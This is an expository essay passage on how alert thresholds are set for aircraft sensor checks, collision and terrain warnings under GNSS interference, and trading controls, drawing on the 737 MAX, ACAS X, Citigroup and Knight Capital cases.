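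The right threshold for a skilled operator in an unpredictable environment depends on why the environment is unpredictable. If the cues are noisy but valid, as they may be for a nurse watching a newborn, the person and the machine may have similar values of d′. In that case, Meyer and Kuchar's formula gives the largest benefit from combining them, provided they use different information. A fairly low threshold could be worthwhile if the nurse has time to check the alerts.

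If there are no valid cues, practice cannot produce forecasting skill, and an alert that prompts a forecast has almost no value. With a D of 0.01 and the watching expert's other figures, the break-even probability is 36%. With a D of 0.001, an alert would not be worthwhile even if the event were certain. The same professional may still be skilled at other tasks, such as recognising a faulty data feed. Alerts for those tasks should have their own thresholds.

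Under the rule, the threshold is highest for an unskilled person in an unpredictable environment. This suits a novice investor, who is unlikely to respond well to a price alert and may do harm by trading on it. But it is too high for public earthquake warnings, because untrained people can take cover quickly and with little risk.

In such cases the alert should usually come with a fixed response, because asking an unskilled person to judge it can make the result worse. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared people's judgments with algorithms'. The algorithms were more accurate in 63 studies, the people were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the algorithms' advantage in noisy environments to consistency, since a person may notice a weak cue one day and overlook the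 same cue the next.

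## How are thresholds set for aircraft sensors and collision warnings?

Aircraft sensor checks are the standard example of a low threshold under the rule of thumb. Thresholds for collision warnings are harder to set because they depend on what two crews will do in the next half-minute.

### How large a gap, and for how long?

Each disagreement alert on the Boeing 737 appears when readings differ by more than a set amount for a set time. The table shows the limits for the three messages described earlier, and a tighter limit that controls software on the 737 MAX, the newest version of the aircraft. FAA (2020), the agency's review of the MAX after two fatal accidents, gives both limits for angle of attack.

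| Left and right readings of | Gap | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | More than 5 knots | 5 seconds | Message to the pilots |
| Altitude | More than 200 feet | 5 seconds | Message to the pilots |
| Angle of attack | More than 10 degrees | 10 seconds | Message to the pilots |
| Angle of attack, flaps retracted (MAX only) | More than 5.5 degrees | A set time | Software stops using both sensors for automatic trim, and a caution light comes on |

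The size limit filters out small, lasting differences between healthy sensors, which have slightly different calibrations and sit in slightly different airflow. If the left display always reads 3 knots higher than the right, the limit must be above 3 knots to prevent a false alarm, because the gap will persist however long the system waits.

The duration requirement filters out large but brief differences. Suppose gusts push the two airspeeds more than 5 knots apart three times on an average flight, and each gap has a 50% chance of continuing through each second. Only 1 gap in 32 lasts 5 seconds, so requiring that duration cuts false alarms from three per flight to about one every 11 flights. If the chance is only 20%, false alarms fall to about one every 1,000 flights.

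A lasting fault passes the same test every time, so waiting 5 seconds makes the evidence of a fault 32 times as strong in the first case and about 3,000 times as strong in the second. How much waiting helps depends on how quickly normal disturbances die away, which engineers can measure on healthy aircraft.

A timer that restarts whenever the readings briefly agree can miss an intermittent fault. A sensor with a loose connection might repeatedly disagree with another for 4 seconds and then agree for 1, never setting off a 5-second alert. A counter that rises while the readings differ and falls while they agree would reach 5 after 7 seconds. Boeing used a counter of this kind on the MAX to compare the stabilizer commands of the two flight control computers. According to the FAA, it trips when the count reaches one second.

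Boeing also got false alarms from that kind of comparison. In test flights of the new software, a warning light came on because the two computers were working from slightly different data. Boeing made their calculations more alike, partly by letting the standby computer use the other's elevator commands. This reduced nuisance alerts without raising the threshold, but one bad signal could now cause errors in both computers, so Boeing added another monitor to check the shared signal.

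### Which sensor is wrong?

A large gap between two sensors' readings is strong evidence that one has failed, but it usually doesn't show which one. If the sensors have the same design and fail equally often, a gap of any size is as likely to come from a bad left sensor as from a bad right one. The Norwich crew could use the standby instrument to tell which airspeed reading was wrong, but the 737 has only two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose.

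If a wire breaks inside a vane's circuit, the computer that reads the vane can detect the fault and stop marking its data as valid. Other systems then use the remaining vane. A bent or badly calibrated vane is more dangerous because its circuit works normally, so the computer marks the wrong angle as valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data, and comparing the vanes is one of the few ways to find it.

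The tighter limit on the MAX guards against such data. MCAS, a function of the flight control software, pushes the aircraft's nose down at high angles of attack. The original version relied on a single vane, and a faulty vane activated it in both accidents. The revised software compares the readings from both vanes and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Boeing based this figure on the sensors' mechanical and electrical tolerances and on normal momentary differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage with the flaps up.

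This method sets the threshold just above normal variation, without explicitly considering how often faults occur or how serious missed faults and false alarms are. It works when faults are much larger than normal variation, because the exact threshold then hardly matters. On the first Boeing 737 MAX that crashed, the two angle-of-attack vanes differed by 21 degrees, which either threshold would have caught.

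The software can reasonably react when the vanes differ by 5.5 degrees, even though the pilots get a disagreement message only at 10. It can stop using both vanes without knowing which is wrong, and an unnecessary shutdown does little harm. According to the FAA, the accompanying alert requires no action from the crew. The disagreement message sends pilots to a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which demands much more attention. If the vanes stayed 7 degrees apart with the flaps up, MCAS would switch off and a caution light would come on, but the pilots would not see the disagreement message.

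When the gap between the two vanes' readings is within the limit, the software uses the median of those readings and the value it chose last time. If the vanes read 1 and 4 degrees and the previous choice was 2, it uses 2. Small swings in one vane therefore affect the aircraft less. The previous value acts as a rough third source, but it doesn't help identify which vane has failed.

### One faulty sensor, several alerts

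Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, both shortly after take-off. On each flight, one faulty vane set off several alerts at once and activated MCAS.

On the Lion Air flight, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose wheel left the runway and continued until the end of the flight, apart from one 20-second break. The accident summary *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* also describes markers on the captain's airspeed display for flying too slowly and too fast. Four seconds after take-off, the first officer called out that the airspeeds disagreed. They were 164 knots on the left and 173 on the right.

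The Ethiopian crew also had a false stall warning. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the captain's displayed speed dropped from 170 to 156 knots and the bar that guides pilots up or down fell to 10 degrees below the horizon.

A crew could easily mistake these alerts for several separate failures. Three independent alerts that each made a stall 20 times as likely would together make it 8,000 times as likely, but if all three come from the same vane, the second and third add almost no evidence of a stall. The displays did not show that the alerts had a common source, and the FAA concluded that neither crew had been able to manage the combination of alerts and stabilizer movement effectively.

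The angle-of-attack disagreement message could have pointed to that source, but on most MAX aircraft it did not work. Boeing had intended it as a standard feature, but the software showed it only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. By Boeing's count, about 20% of airlines had done so. Lion Air had not, so the message never appeared, even though the vanes' readings differed by enough, for long enough, to trigger it.

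A working message might not have saved the flight. Boeing considered the message extra information that pilots did not need to fly safely, and it did not show which side was faulty. The case still shows the risk of judging an alert by its threshold alone, because a correct threshold has no effect if the software never displays the message.

The revised software always enables the message. It also keeps the message on the screen below 400 feet, where the old software could blank it, so that a busy crew does not miss it during landing. Before each aircraft returned to service, mechanics had to hold its vanes at known angles and check the readings. This test can find a badly calibrated vane before take-off, when a false alarm takes some maintenance time but doesn't require a pilot to respond.

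### Testing each sensor against the flight

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a system that can identify which vane is faulty. A healthy vane behaves predictably at certain points in a flight, so Boeing's engineers wrote five software monitors to check for this behaviour. One checks that the vane swings briefly to a high angle as the nose comes up at take-off. Another checks that it reads close to zero once the aircraft has built up enough speed. A third checks for signs of a bird strike, which can knock a vane to a very high angle and cut off the current that keeps it free of ice.

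If a vane fails one of these tests, the software blocks its data or replaces them with a default value so that they do not corrupt other calculations. The pilots see the message "AOA FAIL" and which side has failed. These measures are meant to prevent the other false alerts, such as the stall warning, and to spare the crew a long checklist.

The forecast of a vane's behaviour replaces a third sensor. If one vane still reads 20 degrees when the aircraft is flying fast and level, that vane is wrong whatever the other one reads. The monitors could also detect two vanes failing in the same way, which comparing them would miss. This makes good use of a predictable environment, because the physics of a take-off provides evidence that another identical sensor could not.

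Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records and say the monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack sensor failure they found. The monitors also detected simulated failures that test pilots inserted during flights. However, the engineers may have designed the monitors with some of the past failures in mind, so catching all of those is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch new kinds of failure.

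Boeing does not report how often healthy vanes would have failed the tests, but the same records could be used to estimate this. If there were no false alarms in 3 million flights, one could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in a million flights. The rate matters because a false "AOA FAIL" can do more harm than a false disagreement message. It removes good data and could lead the crew to trust the wrong side, so an "AOA FAIL" message needs stronger evidence.

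The upgrade also adds a switch that turns off the stick shaker. Canada's aviation regulator required a way to silence nuisance warnings after finding that the shaker's constant noise and vibration made it harder for pilots to keep flying safely. Because the switch reduces the harm of a false alarm after it has started, designers can keep a low threshold for a warning that may save the aircraft. A crew could silence a true stall warning by mistake, but this is less likely if another message has already identified the faulty vane.

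In June 2026 Boeing expected regulators to certify the 737-10, the first model with the system, by the end of the year. Deliveries would start in 2027, and airlines would be able to retrofit MAX aircraft already in service.

### Why TCAS alerts during normal flight

Collision avoidance systems have to forecast where two aircraft will be, since they cannot rely on two readings that should agree. The forecast depends on the decisions of both crews. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners worldwide must carry, is a backup to air traffic control. It gives traffic alerts, which point out another aircraft, and resolution advisories, which tell the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

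TCAS extends each aircraft's current path in a straight line and applies a large set of hand-written rules. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how hard these rules are to change. TCAS version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

The rules also produce many nuisance alerts. More than 80% of TCAS alerts recorded around busy US airports happened during normal operations. About half came from one procedure, in which an airliner under air traffic control passes 500 feet above or below an aircraft whose pilot is navigating by sight. If two aircraft in level flight approach head-on with this separation, TCAS always alerts, about 26 seconds before they pass.

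### How ACAS X decides when to alert

In 2009 the FAA began research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its designers specify how encounters tend to develop and how bad each outcome is. A computer then works out when an alert is worthwhile, so the designers don't write those rules themselves.

The process starts with a model of an encounter. For each situation, such as a given height difference, closing speed and time until the aircraft pass, the model gives the probabilities of what will happen in the next moment. These depend on any advisory the pilots have received. The designers then assign penalties and rewards. A near collision, which means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a very large penalty. Starting an alert, strengthening it and reversing its direction have smaller penalties, and ending an alert earns a small reward.

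A method called dynamic programming then finds the action with the lowest expected cost in every situation. It starts with the last moment before the aircraft pass, when the consequences are easiest to calculate, and works backwards. At each earlier moment, it uses the cost it has already calculated for making the best choices from then on.

Suppose two aircraft will pass in 30 seconds, with a 10% chance of a near collision if nobody acts. In 10 seconds, either one aircraft will have levelled off and the danger will be over (an 80% chance), or the risk of a near collision will have risen to 50% (a 20% chance). The penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an alert. Assume for now that an alert always works.

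If the danger is over by the time of the later decision, the system should stay silent, which carries no penalty. If the risk is 50% at that point, the system should alert, because an alert loses 1 point while silence loses 500 on average. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.2 points, a 20% chance of losing 1 point. This is better than alerting immediately, which loses 1 point.

The simple break-even formula would have triggered an alert immediately, because the 10% risk is far above the break-even probability of 0.1%. That formula compares alerting now with never alerting. Dynamic programming also includes the option of alerting later, so it finds the best compromise between early warning and certainty for each situation.

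The results go into a lookup table that the aircraft carries. Once a second, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and uses the table to choose an action. TCAS works with a single best estimate, but ACAS X uses a set of possible situations, each weighted by its probability. The alert threshold is the boundary in the table between staying silent and alerting. It has no fixed value in feet or seconds because it depends on the situation.

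### Pilots who respond late

The example assumed that pilots always respond in time. If they instead respond too late to 1% of alerts given 30 seconds ahead and 5% of those given 20 seconds ahead, an immediate alert carries a penalty of 1 point, plus 1 point for the remaining risk. Waiting carries a penalty of 5.2 points, because pilots respond late more often when the danger is real and time is short.

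| Expected cost in points | Alert now | Wait 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots always respond in time | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1% respond too late now, 5% later | 2 | 5.2 |
| 5% respond too late in either case | 6 | 5.2 |

In the second row, an immediate alert is better. In the third, pilots are less reliable overall, but more time doesn't help them, so waiting is best again. The designer therefore needs to know both how often pilots respond too late and how much an extra 10 seconds would help.

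In work published in 2011, Kochenderfer and James Chryssanthacopoulos built uncertain pilot responses into the optimisation. Their model treats the response as probabilistic, so the system does not depend on every pilot reacting after the same delay. Holland and colleagues say that accounting for uncertainty in both pilots and aircraft movements makes ACAS X significantly more robust than TCAS.

Operator skill thus affects the threshold through a forecast of what pilots will do. But every crew has the same lookup table, so a captain who reacts in 3 seconds is alerted just as early as one who needs 8. This is probably sensible, because a pilot's usual reaction time is a poor predictor of how fast that pilot will respond to a rare and surprising advisory.

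### Choosing the costs

Designers choose the costs in ACAS X partly to get the behaviour they want. Holland and colleagues went through nine versions in fifteen months. After each one, they compared its behaviour with that of TCAS, listed the new system's shortcomings and changed the costs.

This was necessary because the first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds. A crew would have heard contradictory instructions, and the aircraft still came too close. The designers raised the penalty for a reversal and ruled out a second one by making its penalty infinite.

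Early versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive alerts that tell pilots to climb or descend. The designers raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty for telling pilots to fly very differently from how they were already flying. Later versions then gave more advisories to level off or stay within a vertical speed limit, which often matched what the pilots already planned to do.

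A mathematically optimal threshold is therefore only as good as the penalties used to calculate it. The first version was optimal for the problem its designers had specified, but they had not fully described what makes an alert hard to follow. Optimisation made this easier to correct because they could change a penalty and recalculate the whole table, whereas under the old method they would have had to revise many connected rules.

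### How much better was it?

In simulations with the same sensors, the last of the nine versions had 59% less collision risk than TCAS. Holland and colleagues estimated the risk from millions of encounters generated by a model of US air traffic, which drew on nine months of radar data. Scaled to 1,000 near collisions that would happen without either system, their results are:

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
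|---|---|---|
| Near collisions that the system fails to prevent | 19 | 7 |
| Near collisions that the system causes | 16 | 8 |
| Total, before rounding | 36 | 15 |

Nearly half of the remaining risk with TCAS comes from its advisories, which can turn a safe pass into a dangerous one. A false alarm can therefore create danger as well as waste time, so lowering the alert threshold does not always make a collision warning safer.

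ACAS X also gave 59% fewer alerts, according to the paper's abstract and summary, although one passage gives the reduction as 50%. Disruptive alerts fell by 28%. ACAS X did not alert for two level aircraft separated by 500 feet, a situation in which TCAS always alerts. In head-on encounters between level aircraft, it usually alerted later than TCAS when it did alert.

ACAS X reduced both missed collisions and false alarms, which moving a threshold cannot do. The sensors were the same, so the higher sensitivity must have come from better processing of their readings. ACAS X considered many possible paths and the chance to alert later.

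The comparison may overstate the reduction in alerts. It used more than 100,000 real encounters from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so it probably left out encounters in which only ACAS X would have alerted. The designers also used these encounters to adjust the costs, and results are often better on tuning data than on new data.

The simulations used a standard model of how pilots respond, so they do not show what happens when a crew ignores or misunderstands an advisory, or whether pilots would trust later alerts. In 2013 the system had not yet entered service. The FAA was preparing a flight test for that August, and Holland and colleagues planned further simulations with human pilots and with varied pilot responses.

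### When a predictable environment stops being predictable

Another cockpit system warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and sounds "pull up" if the path ahead is too low. Because the terrain is fixed and satellite navigation normally gives an accurate position, a low threshold should work very well here.

Since 2022, interference near war zones has undermined it. Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so aircraft systems lose their position. This loss is usually obvious, like the broken wire in an angle-of-attack vane. Spoofing transmits fake signals, and the receiver passes on a wrong position as if it were valid, as happened with the bent vane.

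Terrain software that receives a false position may calculate that a cruising airliner is inside a mountain. Raising the alert threshold would not help, because the calculated danger is so extreme that any threshold high enough to prevent the false alert would also suppress warnings about real mountains.

Adding a second satellite receiver does little to detect spoofing, because a spoofed signal reaches both receivers and can make them agree on the same wrong position. If the receivers failed independently, each on 1 flight in 10,000, both would fail on only 1 in 100 million, and their agreement would be excellent evidence that the position was correct. Comparing sensors reveals a fault only if the same cause does not affect them all.

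EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, reports false "pull up" terrain warnings in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. A false terrain warning can send an aircraft towards other traffic, and terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts.

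### How common is the interference?

Interference with satellite navigation is now routine on some routes, but most published figures count lost signals or reports of interference, not false terrain warnings. In its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), the international airline association IATA used data recorded on board aircraft and reported 28.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after exposure.

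GPS interference appears to have continued into 2026. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, a CNN report from that year, cites researcher Benoit Figuet's estimate that it affects about 900 flights a day. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 in January and February 2026. The monthly average was almost 50% higher at the start of 2026, but two months are too few to establish a trend.

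Spoofing is harder to count, because crews may not notice or report it. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a Honeywell manager said that EASA had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, and that the true number was probably 50 times higher. Honeywell sells equipment to counter spoofing, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

### Should pilots still pull up?

False alarms greatly reduce the predictive value of a terrain alert. Suppose 1 flight in a million is about to hit the ground, and the system detects every such case. If it also gives a false alarm on 1 flight in 100,000, about 9% of its alerts are true. If interference raises the false alarm rate to 1 flight in 1,000, only 0.1% of its alerts are true.

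Even at 0.1%, pulling up may be the right response, because a crash is much worse than an unnecessary climb. But the best response depends on where the aircraft is. A crew cruising at 37,000 feet is above every mountain on Earth, so it can be sure the warning is false. On an approach through cloud near high ground, the same warning could be true, and the crew may have only seconds to decide.

Ron Hay, president of an international federation of pilots' associations, told Hunt that colleagues regularly encounter the false alarms and that "it's becoming normalized". Another pilot described sometimes having to switch off terrain warnings to silence false ones. Like the new stick shaker switch, this stops a distracting false alarm, but it also leaves the crew without a warning if the aircraft later approaches terrain.

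The terrain system may keep malfunctioning even after the aircraft leaves the affected area and satellite coverage returns, according to RNT Foundation's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again*. A crew that goes back to trusting the system normally as soon as the aircraft leaves the danger zone on the map may therefore do so too early.

According to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, the FAA's guide to satellite interference lists mistrust of cockpit systems and late or inaccurate responses to alerts as possible effects on pilots. These are signs of a cry-wolf effect, but the guide presents them as risks and does not measure how often they occur. A slow response may also mean that the crew has already checked the situation, as with air traffic controllers.

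### What official advice asks crews to do

Official advice focuses on giving pilots other ways to check satellite data. In its July 2026 bulletin, EASA recommends that crews check their position with equipment that does not use satellites, such as radio beacons, and compare satellite time with another clock. They should monitor air traffic control closely near a spoofing area, follow the aircraft manufacturer's instructions and report any anomaly that was unexpected or could affect safety. Airlines should train pilots to recognise interference, assess its effect on terrain warnings and check before departure that backup navigation equipment works.

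Crews also need to know whether to obey a particular "pull up" warning, and in early 2026 airlines and air traffic services did not all follow the same procedure. The *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), by EASA and EUROCONTROL (which coordinates air traffic across Europe), sets 2026 as the target date for harmonising procedures for false terrain alerts. A common procedure would help controllers predict when an aircraft might suddenly climb.

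Better software could remove some false alerts before they reach the crew. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Hunt that filters could detect large jumps in position and time. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so if its reported position jumps 50 miles in a second, the signal is almost certainly false. Like Boeing's tests of the angle-of-attack vanes, such a filter compares the reading with what is physically possible.

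A spoofer could stay below such a limit by moving the false position gradually. Comparing the satellite position with inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, would eventually reveal the discrepancy. But inertial estimates drift during a flight, so the allowed gap between the two positions has to grow with time, which makes a small deception harder to detect.

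## How are thresholds set in trading?

Trading is the rule of thumb's example of where a system should seldom call a person. Market prices are hard to predict, so a large move is weak evidence of a fault. But a trading system can also check the firm's own orders, which are far more predictable, and an order thousands of times the usual size is almost certainly a mistake.

Suppose a fault disrupts trading in a share on 1 day in 10,000. Half of these faults move the price by 5%, but ordinary news also moves it that much on 1 day in 200. After a 5% move, the probability of a fault is about 1%. Now suppose traders mistype 1 order in 10,000, and a tenth of the mistyped orders are thousands of times too large, while only 1 genuine order in 10 million is that big. The probability that such an order is a mistake is about 99%. Faults and mistyped orders have the same base rate, but the huge order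 is 10,000 times stronger evidence of a mistake than the price move is of a fault.

Predictability therefore depends on the quantity a system checks, and one industry can contain both extremes. Dhar's map puts short-term trading close to a coin toss in predictability, which is reasonable for price forecasts but doesn't apply to order checks. Skill also depends on what is being judged. Kahneman and Klein saw little chance of anyone becoming skilled at predicting the price of a single share, but any trader who notices an order for $444 billion will know that it is wrong.

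### Limits on a firm's own orders

Regulators' findings on two expensive errors describe most of the controls that firms use. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) concerns Citigroup's London broker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) concerns a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

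| Control | What it compares | A setting from the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Order value limit | The value of one order with a fixed amount | $2 billion |
| Basket value limit | The total value of orders sent together with a fixed amount | $4 billion |
| Volume limit | The size of an order with the share's average daily trading | 95% |
| Price collar | The price of an order with the best price in the market | 9.5% |
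| Price-move limit | The current price with the price when the order arrived | 15% |

The volume limit depends on the share. A $50 million order may be routine in a very large company but more than a week's trading in a small one, so a fixed dollar limit that suits the large company is far too high for the small one.

A firm can attach a soft warning or a hard block to each limit. A mistaken hard block stops a genuine trade, perhaps while the price moves against the client, so a firm needs stronger evidence to block a trade than to issue a warning. Citigroup's London desk had a soft warning for baskets above $100 million, and its New York desk had a hard block at $4 billion. An automatic shut-off stops a whole strategy or system. Knight had a shut-off for some strategies in one trading group, and it stopped those strategies from trading when results passed a set limit.

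In the United States, brokers set their own thresholds under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule requires them to have pre-trade controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and duplicate orders. A warning after the trade does not satisfy the rule. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

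### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader on a Citigroup desk in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order system accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

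The trader did check the size, but looked at only one field. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The outside price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see this number for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The FCA traced what happened to the basket:

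| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The next system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began to execute, then other controls suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing suspended them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the basket about 14 minutes later. That was 0.3% of the basket but 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start, and the firm lost $48 million. The damage would probably have been much worse if the trading algorithm had not spread the orders over the whole day. Its designers chose this to get a good average price, but it also gave people time to find the mistake.

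The hard block on single orders was set at $2 billion, which was much too high. If the trader had entered the basket correctly, the average order would have been worth about $166,000, and the limit was about 12,000 times that. Even the erroneous orders averaged less than $1.3 billion, which is why 291 of the 349 passed this check and a similar one on the number of shares.

A hard block on the whole basket would have stopped the order. Citigroup had used one in New York since 2013 but had never extended it to London. Its exact level would hardly have mattered, because any limit between $4 billion and $400 billion would have caught the error and still allowed a genuine basket of $1 billion or $2 billion. The angle-of-attack vane error on the Lion Air flight was also so large that having a check mattered more than its exact threshold.

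### 711 warnings in one window

The soft warnings did appear, in a single pop-up that listed 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. Reading them all would have taken 40 screens, but the trader could override every soft warning at once by clicking one button, and did so.

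The most useful message, about the basket's total value, was at the bottom of the list. The system lacked the market data to calculate that value, so the message contained only a notice that it could not be found. Missing data had therefore weakened two checks on the total, the warning and the field that showed −58,000,000. Pilots have the same problem when one faulty vane corrupts several displays.

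A second window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This alert was accurate, brief and on the right person's screen, but it did not stop the trader. Habit may be one reason. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a similar pop-up about price limits that turned out to indicate a real problem. That trader explained that such pop-ups often appeared because of issues with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft warnings were appropriate.

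The pop-up listed hundreds of warnings as separate problems, although they were all evidence of a single mistake. Lower thresholds for the soft warnings would only have made the list longer. The pop-up needed one line at the top comparing the basket with the desk's usual trades.

### Who was watching?

Two teams at Citigroup were supposed to monitor trades as they happened. The first team's screen showed 284 alerts within six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. That team was on leave that day, and a desk that normally watched clients' orders was covering for it. While the market fell, the desk's staff telephoned other traders and read the news to find out why, but they did not connect the fall with the alerts on their own system.

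The second team used software that filtered alerts from many trading systems. The filter removed 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, which covered most of the value at stake. The team sent an email about the remaining eight 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed it up four hours later. A filter like this can limit the number of alerts, but a burst of 234 related alerts is strong evidence of trouble. Grouping them into one alert would have reduced the workload without discarding that evidence.

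The trader eventually found the error when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position that should have been long.

Citigroup's main failure was not having a basket limit, which would have stopped the order whatever anyone did next. The form of the alerts and the response to them were also at fault, and correcting either might have shortened the episode. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Within two weeks of the error, the firm added a $4 billion hard block on baskets and cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

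Citigroup also changed its price-move limit, which suspends trading in a share whose price has moved too far since the order arrived. The bank had raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, which made sense because the pandemic had made markets more volatile. It then did not review the limit for more than two years, although markets had changed again. On the day of the error, the limit suspended only 8 orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have suspended more and reduced the amount sold.

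An alert can also stop working without anyone changing its threshold. In January 2021 Citigroup asked its engineers to switch off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug also disabled the control against repeated orders. That May, an algorithm sent about 600 orders a second for one share, more than a million in all, until an exchange noticed. The firm's own monitors had received no alert because the control was off, so the lack of alerts was not evidence that trading was normal. A regular test with a deliberately bad order would have found the fault.

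### 97 emails at Knight Capital

In late July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August the new orders activated it. The old function no longer counted the shares it had bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after filling the customer's request.

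In 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $6.65 billion of positions it did not want and lost more than $460 million.

The first signs were 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. They named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

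The system had detected the fault about an hour and a half before it could do serious harm, and the evidence was specific, so a different threshold would not have improved those 97 emails. They went to a group of people, none of whom had the job of acting on them. One alert to the person responsible for the router, with an instruction to resolve the fault before the opening, would have been more useful than all 97. The SEC found that a procedure for handling the emails could have prevented the event.

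After the opening, Knight had no check on the ratio of trades to customer orders, which was nearly 19,000 to 1. A limit on order size would not have caught the problem, because the trades averaged about 100 shares each. The price collar blocked only orders more than 9.5% away from the market price, and it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. The SEC lists a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it among the missing controls. This check could have had a very low threshold, because a working router should not buy more shares than the customer wants.

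Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about a second. But the firm had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits or give automatic alerts, so anyone watching had to remember the limit and notice that the account had passed it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

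Knight's response then made matters worse. The firm had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too. When a fault costs about $10 million a minute, the first step should be to stop the system, even if that also interrupts good orders. An automatic shut-off at the account limit would have stopped the router before anyone had to diagnose the problem.

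### Price bands for single shares

Exchanges see prices and orders from every firm but usually can't know what any trader intended, so they have to set thresholds on prices, the less predictable quantity. US exchanges use limit up-limit down, which took effect in 2013. According to NYSE, it replaced the single-stock trading halts introduced after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

The system prevents trades outside a band around a recent average price. The LULD Plan, the body of rules that governs it, defines the band as

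reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price over the previous five minutes. To keep the band from moving constantly, the system updates the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. The width of the band, set as a percentage of the reference price, depends on the type of share, its price and the time of day.

| Previous closing price | Larger shares (Tier 1) | Other shares (Tier 2) |
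|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25, which is 5% either side. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentage limits double, except for Tier 2 shares above $3.

These differences are rough adjustments for predictability. Smaller companies' shares trade less often, so one sizeable order can move the price sharply without any error. The smallest usual price step, one cent, is 1% of a $1 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share, so very cheap shares move in larger percentage steps. Prices also tend to move more near the close, when many investors trade at once. The same 5% move is weaker evidence of disorder in all these cases, so the threshold is higher.

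Bands for funds also depend on how much their prices usually move. Some funds aim to double or triple the daily movement of an index, and NYSE explains that their percentage bands are multiplied by the same factor. A triple fund starting from 10% gets a band of 30%. The LULD Plan's participants have also proposed moving nearly all exchange-traded funds and similar products into Tier 1, which has narrower bands. The price of a fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies usually moves less than a typical small company's share price, so a narrower band can still avoid most false alarms.

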